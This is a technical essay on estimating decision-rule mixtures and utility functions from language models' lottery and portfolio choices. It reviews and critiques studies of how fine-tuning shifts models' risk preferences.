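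### Estimating the shares

The researcher looks for the share and the rule parameters that together make the observed choices most probable:

LL = Σ ln[π·P₁(cₜ) + (1 − π)·P₂(cₜ)]

Expectation-maximisation, a common way to fit a mixture of two rules, alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that each rule produced each choice. The second sets each rule's new share to the average of its probabilities and refits the rule, giving more weight to the choices it probably produced. Suppose the model takes the $12 in 30 of 100 answers, the starting guess for the heuristic's share is 0.6, and the two rules' predictions stay fixed. The probability that the heuristic produced an answer is then 0.964 if the model took the $12 and 0.136 if it didn't, so the heuristic's new share is (30 × 0.964 + 70 × 0.136)/100 = 0.385. Further rounds bring the share down to 0.294, where the mixture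 predicts the observed 30%.

The likelihood of a mixture can have several peaks, so a search for the highest may stop at a lower one. Harrison and Rutström (2009), in *Expected utility theory and prospect theory*, recommend fixing the share at each of a range of values and checking how well the rest of the model fits.

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses repeated answers and first-token probabilities, but each gives only one choice probability per problem. A probability of 0.56 could come from a mixture of two rules or from a single rule that is nearly indifferent between the options. Collecting more answers to the same prompt makes the estimate more precise but can't show which explanation is right. Evidence for a mixture has to come from the pattern across problems, and because a mixture has extra parameters, its fit must be penalized for them or tested on new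 problems.

### When only the shares change

Fine-tuning may leave both rules in place and change only how often the model uses each. In an invented example, the heuristic and expected utility both favour the sure amount on half the problems. On the other half, only the heuristic does. For simplicity, error rates are held constant, at 10% for the heuristic and 5% for expected utility. Fine-tuning reduces the share of choices made with the heuristic from 0.6 to 0.2 and changes nothing else.

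| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount chosen where the rules agree | 92% | 94% |
| Sure amount chosen where they disagree | 56% | 22% |
| Choices that the heuristic predicts correctly | 74% | 58% |
| Choices that expected utility predicts correctly | 68% | 86% |

A researcher who considers only models with a single rule will find that the heuristic fits best before fine-tuning and expected utility fits best afterwards. She will report a structural change, because no error rate makes the heuristic fit the later choices as well as expected utility does. If she also considers a mixture of the two rules, the mixture fits best both times and only the mixing weight π changes, which is a parameter change.

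A single expected utility rule underestimates how often the model's old behaviour comes back. With its best-fitting error rate of 14%, the rule predicts that the model will choose the sure amount in 14% of the choices where it and the heuristic disagree. The model actually chooses the sure amount in 22% of them, because the heuristic still produces a fifth of its choices.

If a mixture contains every candidate rule, any switch between rules counts as a parameter change, because a complete switch only moves one rule's share from 1 to 0. Calling that a mere adjustment would be odd. It is more useful to report both rules' shares, with their uncertainty, and whether a rule has appeared or almost disappeared.

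The observed percentages in this example also don't determine the shares exactly. Before fine-tuning, the researcher has two percentages, 92% and 56%, but three unknowns, the heuristic's share and two error rates. Any heuristic share from 0.48 to 0.64 reproduces both percentages exactly with suitable error rates. After fine-tuning, the range is 0.16 to 0.28. The ranges don't overlap, so if these are the right two rules, the heuristic's share has fallen. To get the exact values of 0.6 and 0.2, the researcher has to assume that the error rates stayed the same, or add problems on which the rules make more finely graded predictions.

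### Mixing across choices, problems and personas

In the formula above, the rule can vary from one answer to the next, even for the same prompt. Choices can also look mixed in aggregate for other reasons.

The rule a model uses may depend on the type of problem. Suppose a model uses the heuristic always and only when the sure amount is a round number, and 60% of the problems have round amounts. Pooled over all problems, the heuristic's share is 0.6. But on any one problem where the rules disagree, the model takes the sure amount either 90% or 5% of the time, not the 56% that a share of 0.6 on every problem would imply. The researcher can detect this by estimating a separate share for each type of problem. If the proportion of round amounts differed before and after fine-tuning, that alone would change the pooled share.

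Alternatively, the rule may depend on who is choosing. *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), an experiment with human players, uses a mixture of this kind, in which the population consists of a few types and each person belongs to one of them. The likelihood for person j multiplies the probabilities of all their choices before averaging over the types:

Lⱼ = π·Πₜ P₁(cⱼₜ) + (1 − π)·Πₜ P₂(cⱼₜ)

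For a language model, a persona or a particular prompt wording can take the place of the person. If 100 personas each answered ten problems like the $12 one and the rule varied from choice to choice, most would take the sure amount about five or six times. If the rule varied between personas instead, about 60 of them would take it about nine times and the other 40 hardly ever. The overall rate would be 56% in both cases. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compares lottery choices simulated by language models with those of human participants, and summarises risk preferences with a constant relative risk aversion utility function. A single function fitted to choices pooled across personas could be an average that describes none of them.

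This distinction affects what a developer should expect after fine-tuning, because a lower heuristic share across personas could mean that some personas have switched decision rules completely while others behave exactly as before.

Both likelihoods also treat answers as independent given the rule. That is reasonable for separate prompts, but not if the model's earlier choices are in its context. *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) prompts models to choose a letter with a stated probability, and in one condition the prompt lists their earlier choices. A model in that condition could compensate for having picked A too often, and so match the stated probability overall without mixing independently.

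### Expected utility and prospect theory in one sample

Harrison and Rutström asked whether expected utility and prospect theory could both be at work in the same set of human choices. They gave each of 158 people, mostly business students at the University of Central Florida, 60 choices between two lotteries, and played out three at random for real money. For 63 people, the prizes were gains of $0 to $15. Another 58 received $15 at the start and faced losses of $0 to $15, so their possible final amounts were the same as the first group's. The other 37 received $8 and faced gains and losses of $3 or $8. Excluding the few cases where people said they were indifferent left 9,311 choices.

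They applied expected utility to the final amount, including the starting money, so it makes no difference under this rule whether the same amount comes from a gain or from a smaller loss. They applied prospect theory to gains and losses relative to the starting money, where the difference does matter.

In the mixture, expected utility had a share of 0.55 and prospect theory 0.45. The 95% interval for expected utility's share ran from 0.41 to 0.69, so the data are compatible with an even split. The parameters of prospect theory changed a good deal once the theory no longer had to account for every choice.

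| Parameter | One rule for all choices | Mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility: exponent | 0.867 | 0.846 |
| Prospect theory: exponent for gains | 0.710 | 0.614 |
| Prospect theory: exponent for losses | 0.723 | 0.312 |
| Prospect theory: loss weight λ | 1.380 | 5.781 |
| Prospect theory: probability parameter γ | 0.911 | 0.681 |

When prospect theory was fitted alone, it looked almost like expected utility. Its loss weight was not far above 1, and its probability parameter was statistically indistinguishable from 1. Both moved well away from 1 when the two rules were fitted together as a mixture. In the single fit, choices in line with expected utility had probably pulled the estimates towards values that suited neither those choices nor the rest.

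A researcher who fits only prospect theory to a language model before and after fine-tuning could be misled in the same way. If training only raised the share of choices made by expected utility, the fitted λ and γ would both move towards 1. The researcher would conclude that the model had become less averse to losses and better at handling probabilities, although neither rule had changed.

However, the jump in λ from 1.38 to 5.78 exaggerates the change in loss aversion. When gains and losses have different exponents, λ gives their relative weight only at a stake of $1. At $8, a stake participants faced, a loss weighs about 1.4 times as much as an equal gain in the single-rule fit and about 3.1 times as much in the mixture. Harrison and Rutström also fixed the choice sensitivity at 1 for both rules, so for the 58 people who saw only losses, λ determines how strongly choices respond to differences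 in value. Part of the increase in λ may therefore reflect more decisive choices rather than stronger loss aversion.

Harrison and Rutström compared the fits with Vuong's test, which uses the difference in log-likelihood on each choice. Between the two single rules, the test strongly favoured prospect theory, with a statistic of −10.33. Keeping only prospect theory on that basis would have meant discarding a rule that accounts for half the choices in the mixture. But when they tested prospect theory alone against the mixture, the statistic was −0.56, which favours the mixture but is far from significant, even without a correction for the mixture's two additional parameters. This test gives weaker evidence for a second rule than the interval for the share does.

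Harrison and Rutström also mention an older interpretation by the economist Richard Quandt, who thought a share well between 0 and 1 might mean that some unknown third model generated the data and the mixture happened to approximate it. They prefer to treat the two processes as real. For a language model, Quandt's interpretation seems hard to dismiss, because nobody has independent grounds for thinking that its choices follow either of two theories of human choice.

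Harrison and Rutström deliberately left open whether the mixing occurs across people, choices or tasks, so a share of 0.55 does not mean that 55% of people maximise expected utility. They cite evidence that the same person may follow expected utility more closely on some kinds of lottery than on others. When they let the share and the other parameters depend on characteristics such as sex, age and ethnicity, the predicted share for expected utility was close to 1 for some participants and spread out over lower values for the rest, so the participants did not divide cleanly into two types. For the people who saw only gains, expected utility is prospect theory with γ fixed at 1, so in that group the mixture combines two parameter settings of one formula.

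### Memorising and generalising during training

Harrison and Rutström estimated shares at one point in time. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on artificial prediction tasks to see how shares change as a network learns. They studied in-context learning, in which a network adapts its predictions to the examples in its prompt without changing its weights.

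In the simplest task, the network sees a sequence of balls drawn from an urn and predicts the next one. Its training data come from a fixed number of urns, and that number is called the task diversity. One way to predict, which the researchers call memorising, is to work out which training urn the balls probably came from. The other, generalising, is to assume that the urn could have any composition and predict from the observed frequencies, after adding one imaginary ball of each colour to the counts.

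Suppose there are only two training urns, one with 90% red balls and the other with 10%, and the sequence so far has three red balls and one blue. The memorising predictor assigns a probability of 99% to the first urn, so it gives red a probability of 0.89. The generalising predictor gives red a probability of (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.67.

Wurgaft and colleagues measured where a network h lies between the generalising predictor G and the memorising predictor M:

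relative distance = ½ × (1 + [d(h,G) − d(h,M)] / d(G,M))

Here d is a distance between predictions. The result is 0 if the network matches the generalising predictor and 1 if it matches the memorising one. With absolute differences as the distance, a network that gave red a probability of 0.78 in the example would score 0.5. A network that was doing something else, and was equally far from both predictors, would also score 0.5. The absolute distances, which the researchers also report, help distinguish these cases.

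Their account of the results is a mixture of M and G in which training moves the share. The log-odds of memorising after N training steps are

η = g·N^(1−a)·ΔL − C

and the share of the memorising predictor is 1/(1 + e^(−η)). ΔL is how much better the memorising predictor does on the training data, measured as the difference in average loss. C is a penalty for its greater complexity. Wurgaft and colleagues estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each predictor needs and taking the smallest file size. A memorising predictor has to store every urn, so C grows with the task diversity. The constants g and a set how quickly evidence from training accumulates, and a third constant controls how heavily complexity counts.

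Early in training, N is small and the penalty dominates, so the network generalises. Memorising has a lower loss on the training data, and as N grows this advantage eventually outweighs the penalty. The switch comes when η reaches zero:

N* = [C / (g·ΔL)]^(1/(1−a))

Since a lies between 0 and 1, the exponent is greater than 1. If a were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple the time to the switch. The formula predicts that the switch comes disproportionately later as the number of training tasks rises. When there are so many tasks that the two predictors hardly differ, ΔL approaches zero and the network might never switch. Near N*, a small amount of further training should change behaviour a lot.

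The networks largely behaved as predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to predictions from 11 training runs at a time. Across 72 combinations of settings, the mixture explained 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions on a linear regression task, and its shares correlated at 0.98 or more with the relative distances. An earlier method that estimates a separate share for every combination of training time and task diversity would often need more than 900 parameters to do the same. The predicted switch times also matched the observed ones well, except for the last two switches, a mismatch the researchers link to the learning-rate schedule. Wider networks memorised more readily, which the fitted model represents as a lower complexity penalty.

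All of these networks were trained from scratch on artificial tasks, so the study doesn't estimate when fine-tuning would make a pretrained language model abandon a heuristic. A pretrained model may already use both rules, in proportions that depend on the prompt, and it doesn't start with a simple preference for short programs. Two predictors also account for nearly all of the behaviour on these tasks, and the fitted model covers only sequences from the training tasks.

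The idea of following the share through training does seem transferable. If a fine-tuned model can change its dominant rule within a few hundred steps, testing only at the start and end would miss the change, and two developers who stopped at slightly different points could report opposite results. Saving several intermediate versions and estimating the share for each would show whether the share was still changing.

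Wurgaft and colleagues describe a network that averages two predictions before it answers, whereas the formula at the start of this section was introduced as a model that uses one rule or the other on each occasion. Both descriptions give the same probability for a single answer, 0.56 in the $12 problem, so fitting a mixture to behaviour cannot show which is right, however many independent repetitions there are.

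### Reasoning, memorisation and guessing

*On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It* (Radha and Goktas, 2025) also uses a mixture to divide up a language model's answers to exam questions. Radha and Goktas gave GPT-4o-mini the 198 difficult multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond and moved the correct answer between the four positions. They assumed that the model answers each question by a mixture of reasoning, memorisation and guessing. They also assumed that reasoning always succeeds, that guessing succeeds 25% of the time, and that memorisation always succeeds when the correct answer is in a favoured position and succeeds 25% of the time otherwise.

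They calculated the shares from two accuracies, one for the favoured position (80% in their example) and one for the rest (45%). The memorisation share is (0.80 − 0.45)/0.75 = 0.47, and the reasoning share is (0.45 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.27. Guessing accounts for the remaining 0.27.

The shares of these components can be calculated only because Radha and Goktas fixed all the success rates in advance. The three shares add up to 1, so only two are unknown, and the two accuracies determine them exactly, leaving no data to test the solution. If reasoning succeeded 80% of the time, which is plausible for such questions, the same accuracies would give a reasoning share of 0.36 and a guessing share of 0.17. At a success rate of 62.5%, the reasoning share would be 0.53 and the guessing share zero. The results also depend on the assumption that memorisation scores 25% when the answer is not in the model's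 favoured position. A model that simply picked that position would score 0%. With that change, and perfect reasoning again, the memorisation share drops to 0.35 and the reasoning share rises to 0.38.

Radha and Goktas check their model by using the shares to predict each question's average accuracy, and they report near-perfect agreement for most questions. But they calculated the shares from the same accuracies, so putting them back into the equations has to return the original numbers. The exceptions are questions with an average accuracy below about 40%. The formula gives a negative reasoning share when accuracy outside the favoured position is under 25%, which is possible only if the average is below 44%. Setting these negative shares to zero may explain the mismatches. The correlation of 0.91 between reasoning share and accuracy is no better as evidence, because the reasoning share is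 a rescaled version of the accuracy at three of the four positions.

What the two accuracies do show is that the position of the correct answer affects GPT-4o-mini's performance. Calling that effect memorisation is an interpretation.

Asking each question again with ten options instead of four would help to separate reasoning from guessing. Guessing would then succeed 10% of the time, while reasoning should succeed as often as before if it is a separate process. In the example, if reasoning produces a 0.27 share of the answers and is always correct, the predicted accuracy outside the favoured position is 34%. If its share is 0.53 and it is correct 62.5% of the time, the prediction is 38%. The test assumes that the extra options leave the shares unchanged, which one could check with a third version of the questions.

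## Utility models fitted to base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs*, return to a single decision rule per model. They gave lottery choices to two base models and four models made from them by further training, all openly available and with seven or eight billion parameters. They then fitted many candidate utility functions to each model's choices to find the family that predicted them best. In a second experiment, they fine-tuned all six models to follow utility functions chosen in advance.

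### The lotteries and the candidates

Each question offers two lotteries, each with two possible gains. In one example, A is a 60% chance of $500 and a 40% chance of $200, while B is a 30% chance of $1,000 and a 70% chance of $50. Wang and colleagues generated 10,000 questions in which both lotteries have the same expected value, so that only the attitude to risk matters. For another 10,000, they drew the lotteries independently, so a model often has to weigh a higher expected value against a higher risk.

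The researchers sampled the models' answers at a temperature of 0.7 and kept only the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. With these settings, a model that gives option A a probability of 83% and option B 17% will always answer A. The recorded choices are therefore more consistent than the model's probabilities imply, and a choice sensitivity fitted to them will tend to be too high.

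Ten families of utility function competed. The appendix gives accuracy scores for these seven:

| Family | Utility of a payoff x | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Power | x^α | One exponent sets the attitude to risk |
| CRRA (constant relative risk aversion) | (x^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln x if γ = 1 | Multiplying all payoffs by the same factor never changes a choice |
| CARA (constant absolute risk aversion) | (1 − e^(−αx))/α | Adding the same amount to all payoffs never changes a choice |
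| HARA (hyperbolic absolute risk aversion) | ((1 − γ)/γ)(a + bx)^γ | A general family with CRRA and CARA as special cases |
| Expo-power, labelled SAHA | (1 − e^(−αx^(1−θ)))/α | Risk aversion can rise or fall as payoffs grow |
| Prospect theory | x^α for gains, −λ\|x\|^β for losses | Losses count differently from gains |
| Epstein–Zin | Values the whole lottery at once | Attitudes to risk and to timing are separate |

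The other three are a quadratic function, a three-piece curve that is risk-seeking only for intermediate amounts, and linear utility, which amounts to expected value. The accuracy tables omit all three, so they don't show whether any of the language models chose the option with the higher expected value.

Wang and colleagues combined each family with the logistic choice function and estimated its parameters by Bayesian methods. These methods start from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before any data, and update it with the observed choices to give a posterior distribution. They then predicted choices on questions left out of the fitting. The score is the percentage of correct predictions, so a correct prediction counts the same whether the fitted model favoured that option slightly or strongly.

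### The best fits

These are the two highest scores for each model on the lotteries with different expected values.

| Model | Best family | Accuracy | Next best | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Epstein–Zin | 69.60% | CRRA | 52.28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Epstein–Zin | 93.88% | HARA | 56.20% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRRA | 74.86% | SAHA | 72.36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | CRRA | 82.72% | SAHA | 72.36% |
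| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Epstein–Zin | 73.68% | SAHA | 57.52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | SAHA | 60.12% | CRRA and CARA | 53.16% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that utility functions describe instruction-tuned models better than pre-trained models or models "aligned" with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. But we can use the table as evidence about fine-tuning only if we know which model each fine-tuned model started from.

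Each of the two Instruct models was trained from its base model, so each pair allows a before-and-after comparison. Meta post-trained Llama 3 with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Qwen2.5 went through supervised fine-tuning on millions of examples, then two stages of reinforcement learning (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). The second stage uses a reward model that scores qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness.

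DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B also descends directly from the base Llama model. DeepSeek made it by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 800,000 examples (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). This was supervised training on the outputs of the larger R1 model, with no reinforcement learning on the small one (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026), so the RLHF label describes this model poorly. The two Instruct models, which have the best fits in the table, did receive preference-based training.

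Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built Qwen2.5-Math-7B by continuing to pre-train a Qwen2.5 base model on more than a trillion tokens of mathematical material, as they describe in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*. Wang and colleagues list the model as instruction-tuned, but Qwen, the Alibaba team that released it, calls it a base model and advises against using the series for anything except mathematics. Comparing it with Qwen2.5-7B therefore tests continued pre-training, on a far larger scale than ordinary fine-tuning.

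The table suggests two conclusions that the formulas and complete results do not support. The first is that both Instruct pairs show parameter changes, since the winning family stays the same and only its accuracy rises. The second is that the distilled and mathematical models show structural changes, since their winning families differ from those of their base models.

### Families that rank lotteries identically

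Several of the competing families can't be distinguished by how they rank lotteries. For a single lottery, the Epstein–Zin formula raises each payoff to the power 1 − α, takes the probability-weighted average, and converts it back into a certainty equivalent in dollars. Its other two parameters, which concern timing, rescale this amount without changing the ranking. CRRA with γ equal to α averages the same powers, so it ranks all lotteries the same way, apart from any effect of a small constant that Wang and colleagues added for numerical stability.

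For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the estimate of α is 3.533, which gives certainty equivalents of about $272 for option A in the example and $58 for option B. CRRA with γ = 3.533 also ranks A above B, and it would give the same answers as Epstein–Zin on the other questions. It should therefore score about 93.88%. The reported CRRA score is 55.76%, and the difference must come from the fitting.

The prior for the choice sensitivity may be responsible, because it makes values above about 4 unlikely for every utility family. With γ = 3.533 and payoffs in the hundreds, CRRA utilities differ only in the fifth decimal place or beyond, so a CRRA model would need a sensitivity of about 150,000 to choose A 88% of the time. Epstein–Zin values are in dollars, so a much smaller sensitivity is enough.

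Other families overlap too. If γ is below 1, CRRA is power utility on a different scale. Prospect theory also reduces to power utility when all payoffs are gains, as they are here. The estimated γ for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is 0.564, so a power function with an exponent of 0.436 would make the same predictions. However, the fitted power function scored 70.96%, almost 12 points below CRRA.

The best-fitting utility family is CRRA for Qwen2.5-7B and Epstein–Zin for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but this difference is not evidence of a new decision rule. The best family for Qwen2.5-Math-7B also changes with the set of questions, without further training. On lotteries with equal expected values, it is CARA, with 72.36% against 64.08% for Epstein–Zin.

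The SAHA result for the distilled model is also hard to interpret. SAHA becomes power utility as its parameter α approaches zero, and the 94% interval for α runs from 0.000 to 0.160. Epstein–Zin, which fit the base model best, scored 31.20% on the distilled model's choices. Reversing each of its predictions would give 68.80%, higher than SAHA's 60.12%. A score so far below chance means the fit failed, so it can't show that the base model's rule no longer applies.

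### Results that cannot be taken at face value

The results for the Qwen pair have a more basic problem. On the lotteries with different expected values, the base and Instruct versions have the same scores to two decimal places for six of the seven families, and only the CRRA scores differ. The choice sensitivity estimates under CRRA are also identical, with a mean of 0.883, a standard deviation of 1.640 and an interval from 0.123 to 4.549.

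On lotteries with equal expected values, the two models have four identical scores, including 68.56% for CRRA. Two others differ by exactly 20 points, as they would if someone had mistyped one digit. Two separately trained models are unlikely to match this closely by chance. Most likely, one model's results were entered in the other's row, so the increase from 74.86% to 82.72% should not count as evidence about instruction tuning until someone has checked it.

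The scores for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are also inconsistent. On the lotteries with equal expected values, CARA scored 20.12% and Epstein–Zin 82.98%. The priors allow only risk-averse versions of both functions. When both gains of one lottery lie between the two gains of the other, every risk-averse function prefers the narrower lottery, so the two functions must agree. This happens in at least half of the questions on average, but a gap of 62.86 points would require them to disagree on at least 62.86% of questions. The formulas as printed therefore can't have produced both scores.

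If the 93.88% is correct, the Llama pair still provides some evidence of a change, because Epstein–Zin predicts the Instruct model's choices much better than the base model's (69.60%). The risk-aversion parameter, α, also rises from 0.907 to 3.533, but the base model's choices apparently provided almost no information about its risk aversion, so there is no reliable starting value from which to measure a change. The base model's posterior for α (mean 0.907, standard deviation 0.585) is close to the prior (mean 0.80, standard deviation 0.60), and its other three parameters also stayed close to their priors.

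Even the good fit for the Instruct model is compatible with the heuristic of choosing the lottery with the higher minimum gain. With α at 3.533, Epstein–Zin weights the smaller gain so heavily that the lottery with the higher minimum has the higher utility whenever that minimum is at least 1.9 times the other, whatever the larger gains are. Given how Wang and colleagues drew the payoffs, this covers more than half of the questions, and the two rules will often agree on the rest. A model that only compared the minimum gains would therefore look like a very risk-averse maximiser of expected utility. The ten candidates include no heuristics, so the comparison can't show whether instruction tuning raised the model's risk aversion or taught it to look at the worst outcome.

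### When no candidate fits well

Wang and colleagues argue that a utility function is informative about a model only if it predicts new choices reasonably well, but they set no fixed threshold. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) requires at least 85% accuracy on held-out choices before using fitted utilities. All 28 combinations of model and topic in that paper pass, with a mean accuracy of 94.4%. Its models chose between outcomes such as policies or countries rather than between lotteries, and such choices are probably easier to fit. In the lottery study, only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reaches 85%.

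The poor fit for the other five models is also a finding, but it has several possible causes. A model may choose partly at random. If it picks its preferred lottery only 60% of the time on every question, no decision rule can predict more than 60% of its choices on average. A model may also choose consistently but follow a rule that wasn't tested, such as preferring the option labelled A. Asking each question many times, with the options in both orders, would distinguish these explanations. If a model answers the same way 95 times out of 100 but no candidate rule predicts more than 60% of its choices, it must be following some other rule.

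The prompting could also have lowered the scores. Qwen advises against using its base models for conversation, and Wang and colleagues note that base models need more controlled prompting to give consistent answers. The Instruct models received the questions in chat format, so the base and Instruct versions differ in prompting as well as training.

Wang and colleagues tested the distilled model under the most unusual conditions. They limited all answers to 50 tokens and gave this model sample questions with one-letter answers so that it would reply in the same way. DeepSeek allows up to 32,768 tokens when it evaluates such models, because they normally write out their reasoning first. The distilled model's score of 60.12% was therefore obtained with almost no room to reason. Wang and colleagues report that reasoning models often got stuck in their reasoning without giving an answer, and they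 leave a proper study of these models to future work. Other experiments on risky choice have let reasoning models reason before they choose.

### Fine-tuning toward six target functions

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues chose six target functions, generated choices from them, and trained each of the six models on those choices, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DPO. Three targets are CRRA functions with parameters 1 (logarithmic utility), 0.71 (milder risk aversion) and −5 (strong risk-seeking). Two are CARA functions with parameters 0.1 and 2. The last is a prospect theory function with a loss weight of 2.25 and a reference point of $500, so payoffs below $500 count as losses.

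Training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small set of additional ones. The table gives the percentage of held-out choices on which the trained model agreed with its target, first after supervised fine-tuning and then after DPO. The oracle is the target function itself, which scores below 100% because the generated choices contain some randomness.

| Model | CRRA, 1 | CRRA, −5 | CARA, 0.1 | Prospect theory |
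|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.1 / 92.3 | 75.0 / 97.6 | 60.4 / 88.2 | 79.6 / 89.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 83.4 / 92.2 | 92.3 / 98.3 | 73.0 / 92.1 | 85.2 / 92.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.0 / 88.6 | 94.1 / 97.8 | 94.7 / 96.4 | 87.1 / 88.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.9 / 85.2 | 86.3 / 94.7 | 57.6 / 90.3 | 79.3 / 84.6 |
| Oracle | 94.31 | 99.87 | 98.68 | 94.69 |

DPO came closer to the target in 32 of the 36 combinations of model and function. All four exceptions involve Qwen models and CARA targets. Part of DPO's advantage may come from cleaner data. The appendix describes the preferred answer in DPO's data as the option with the higher utility, whereas the labels for supervised fine-tuning included the choice function's random errors.

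No utility function predicted the base Llama model's original choices well, but with DPO the model learned logarithmic utility as accurately as its Instruct version did. A poor fit before training therefore doesn't prevent a model from learning a given utility function.

Examples in the prompt had no such effect. Wang and colleagues showed the untrained models up to 40 choices made by a target function and asked them to continue in the same way, but agreement with the target didn't improve as they added examples. On the Grable and Lytton questionnaire, however, which measures financial risk tolerance with 13 multiple-choice items, instructions to answer as a cautious investor generally lowered the models' scores, and instructions to answer as an aggressive trader raised them. The models seemed to act out a familiar attitude to risk much more easily than they could infer one from choices.

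High agreement with a target function does not show which rule the trained model follows. The CRRA function with a parameter of −5 ranks lotteries by the average sixth power of their payoffs, so it prefers any lottery whose larger gain is at least 31% above the other's, whatever the probabilities. A model that had learned only to pick the biggest prize would agree with the target on all those questions. The 97.6% agreement for Llama-3.1-8B could reflect either rule or a blend of the two.

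The published tables compare each trained model only with its own target, so they don't show whether another family, or a heuristic, would have predicted the same choices as well. Wang and colleagues could check this by refitting all ten families and a few heuristics to the choices made after training. This would be a modest addition, since they already have the models' choices from before training. But for most of these models, the fit before training is too poor to show whether only the parameters changed.

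### Four options and questionnaires

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the DPO training carried over to other formats. With four lotteries to choose from, agreement with the target ranged from 71.0% to 94.2%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. For the strongly risk-seeking target, the models reached only 78.5% to 85.8%, while the oracle reached 99.61%. With two options, the same models had been within about six points of the oracle. The models had never answered with the letters C and D in training, which may explain part of the gap. The best two lotteries are also more often close in value when there are four, and a model that had learned only an approximate version of the target rule would make more mistakes on those choices. The above-chance scores aren't evidence against the biggest-prize heuristic, which works with any number of options.

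Training on lotteries also changed answers to questions that contain no lotteries. On the Grable and Lytton risk-tolerance scale, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 28.14 (above average) after training toward the risk-seeking function and 22.46 (below average) after training toward logarithmic utility. The other five models' scores shifted in the same direction.

The researchers then gave the DOSPERT questionnaire to Qwen2.5-7B and three versions trained toward the CRRA targets. Respondents rate how likely they are to engage in each of 30 risky activities, drawn from five areas of life, and how risky each one seems. Financial risk-taking differed most between the versions, and the risk-seeking version had the highest score. The ethical, social, recreational and health items changed much less. If a single exponent governed all of the model's choices, changing it would probably have affected the five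 areas more evenly.

The version with the most risk-seeking target also rated the activities as less risky. In expected utility, the exponent determines how willing someone is to accept a risk, not how large they judge the risk to be. The lottery training must therefore have changed something other than an exponent, perhaps a general tendency to speak favourably of financial risk. A utility function fitted only to lottery choices would not capture this change.

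## Fine-tuning toward a utility function chosen in advance

Wang and colleagues trained language models on choices generated by a target function, so the models could learn any rule that matched those choices often enough. A more direct method is to write the target formula into the training loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce. The economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster did this in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and choices between two investment portfolios.

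### Logits as differences in value

Buchanan and Foster describe each portfolio by its expected return and standard deviation, and end the prompt with "I choose Option", so that the next token should be A or B. Before it emits a token, a language model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of them all. That sum is the same for A and B, so it cancels in their ratio:

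P(A) / P(B) = e^(u_A − u_B)

Here u is the logit and the sampling temperature is 1, so the gap between the two logits is the log-odds of choosing A over B, as θ(V_A − V_B) is in the choice function from the first section. Economists derive that function by assuming that people add random noise to each option's value and pick the higher total. Buchanan and Foster prove that sampling a token from a softmax is equivalent to this if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution.

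The equivalence holds for every network that ends in a softmax, whatever rule it follows. A model that looked only at the expected returns would have logits too. What the data could contradict is the further assumption that the gap follows a particular formula:

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²

u_A − u_B = κ(Δμ − βΔR)

In these formulas, μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is the standard deviation, and Δ is the difference between A and B. Because R is the average squared return, V is the expected utility of someone with the utility function x − βx². The parameter β measures risk aversion, and if it is zero, V is the expected return. The scale κ is the choice sensitivity, in logits per unit of V.

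Buchanan and Foster estimate both parameters by regressing the logit gaps on Δμ and ΔR. The first coefficient is κ and the second is −κβ, so β is the negative of the second divided by the first. They present every pair in both orders and combine the two gaps to remove any constant preference for one label. The logits are exact, so any residual is a departure from the formula rather than sampling noise.

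### Writing the formula into the loss

For fine-tuning, Buchanan and Foster choose a target β* and a scale κ. In its simplest form, the loss is the average squared distance between the network's logit gap and the gap that the formula prescribes:

Loss = average of [(u_A − u_B) − κ(Δμ − β*ΔR)]²

Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%, while B has 6% and 10%. Then Δμ is 6 and ΔR is 1,044 − 136 = 908. With β* = 0.0001 and κ = 1, the prescribed gap is 6 − 0.09 = 5.91. The untrained Llama's estimated parameters give a gap of about −0.09, so training raises the logit of A relative to B.

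The researchers trained one copy of the model toward a β* of 0.0001, which is nearly risk-neutral, and another toward 0.0045. These are the estimates on pairs that the training data did not contain:

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | κ | β | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.039 | 0.0091 | 0.886 |
| Trained toward β* = 0.0001 | 1.001 | 0.000087 | 0.999 |
| Trained toward β* = 0.0045 | 0.719 | 0.00456 | 0.994 |

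Buchanan and Foster call the second target "more risk averse", but it is so only relative to the first. Both targets have a lower β than the model started with. At equal expected returns, raising the standard deviation from 10% to 55%, the full range on their menus, lowers V by 27 points before training, by 13 points in the model with β = 0.0045, and by a quarter of a point in the nearly risk-neutral model.

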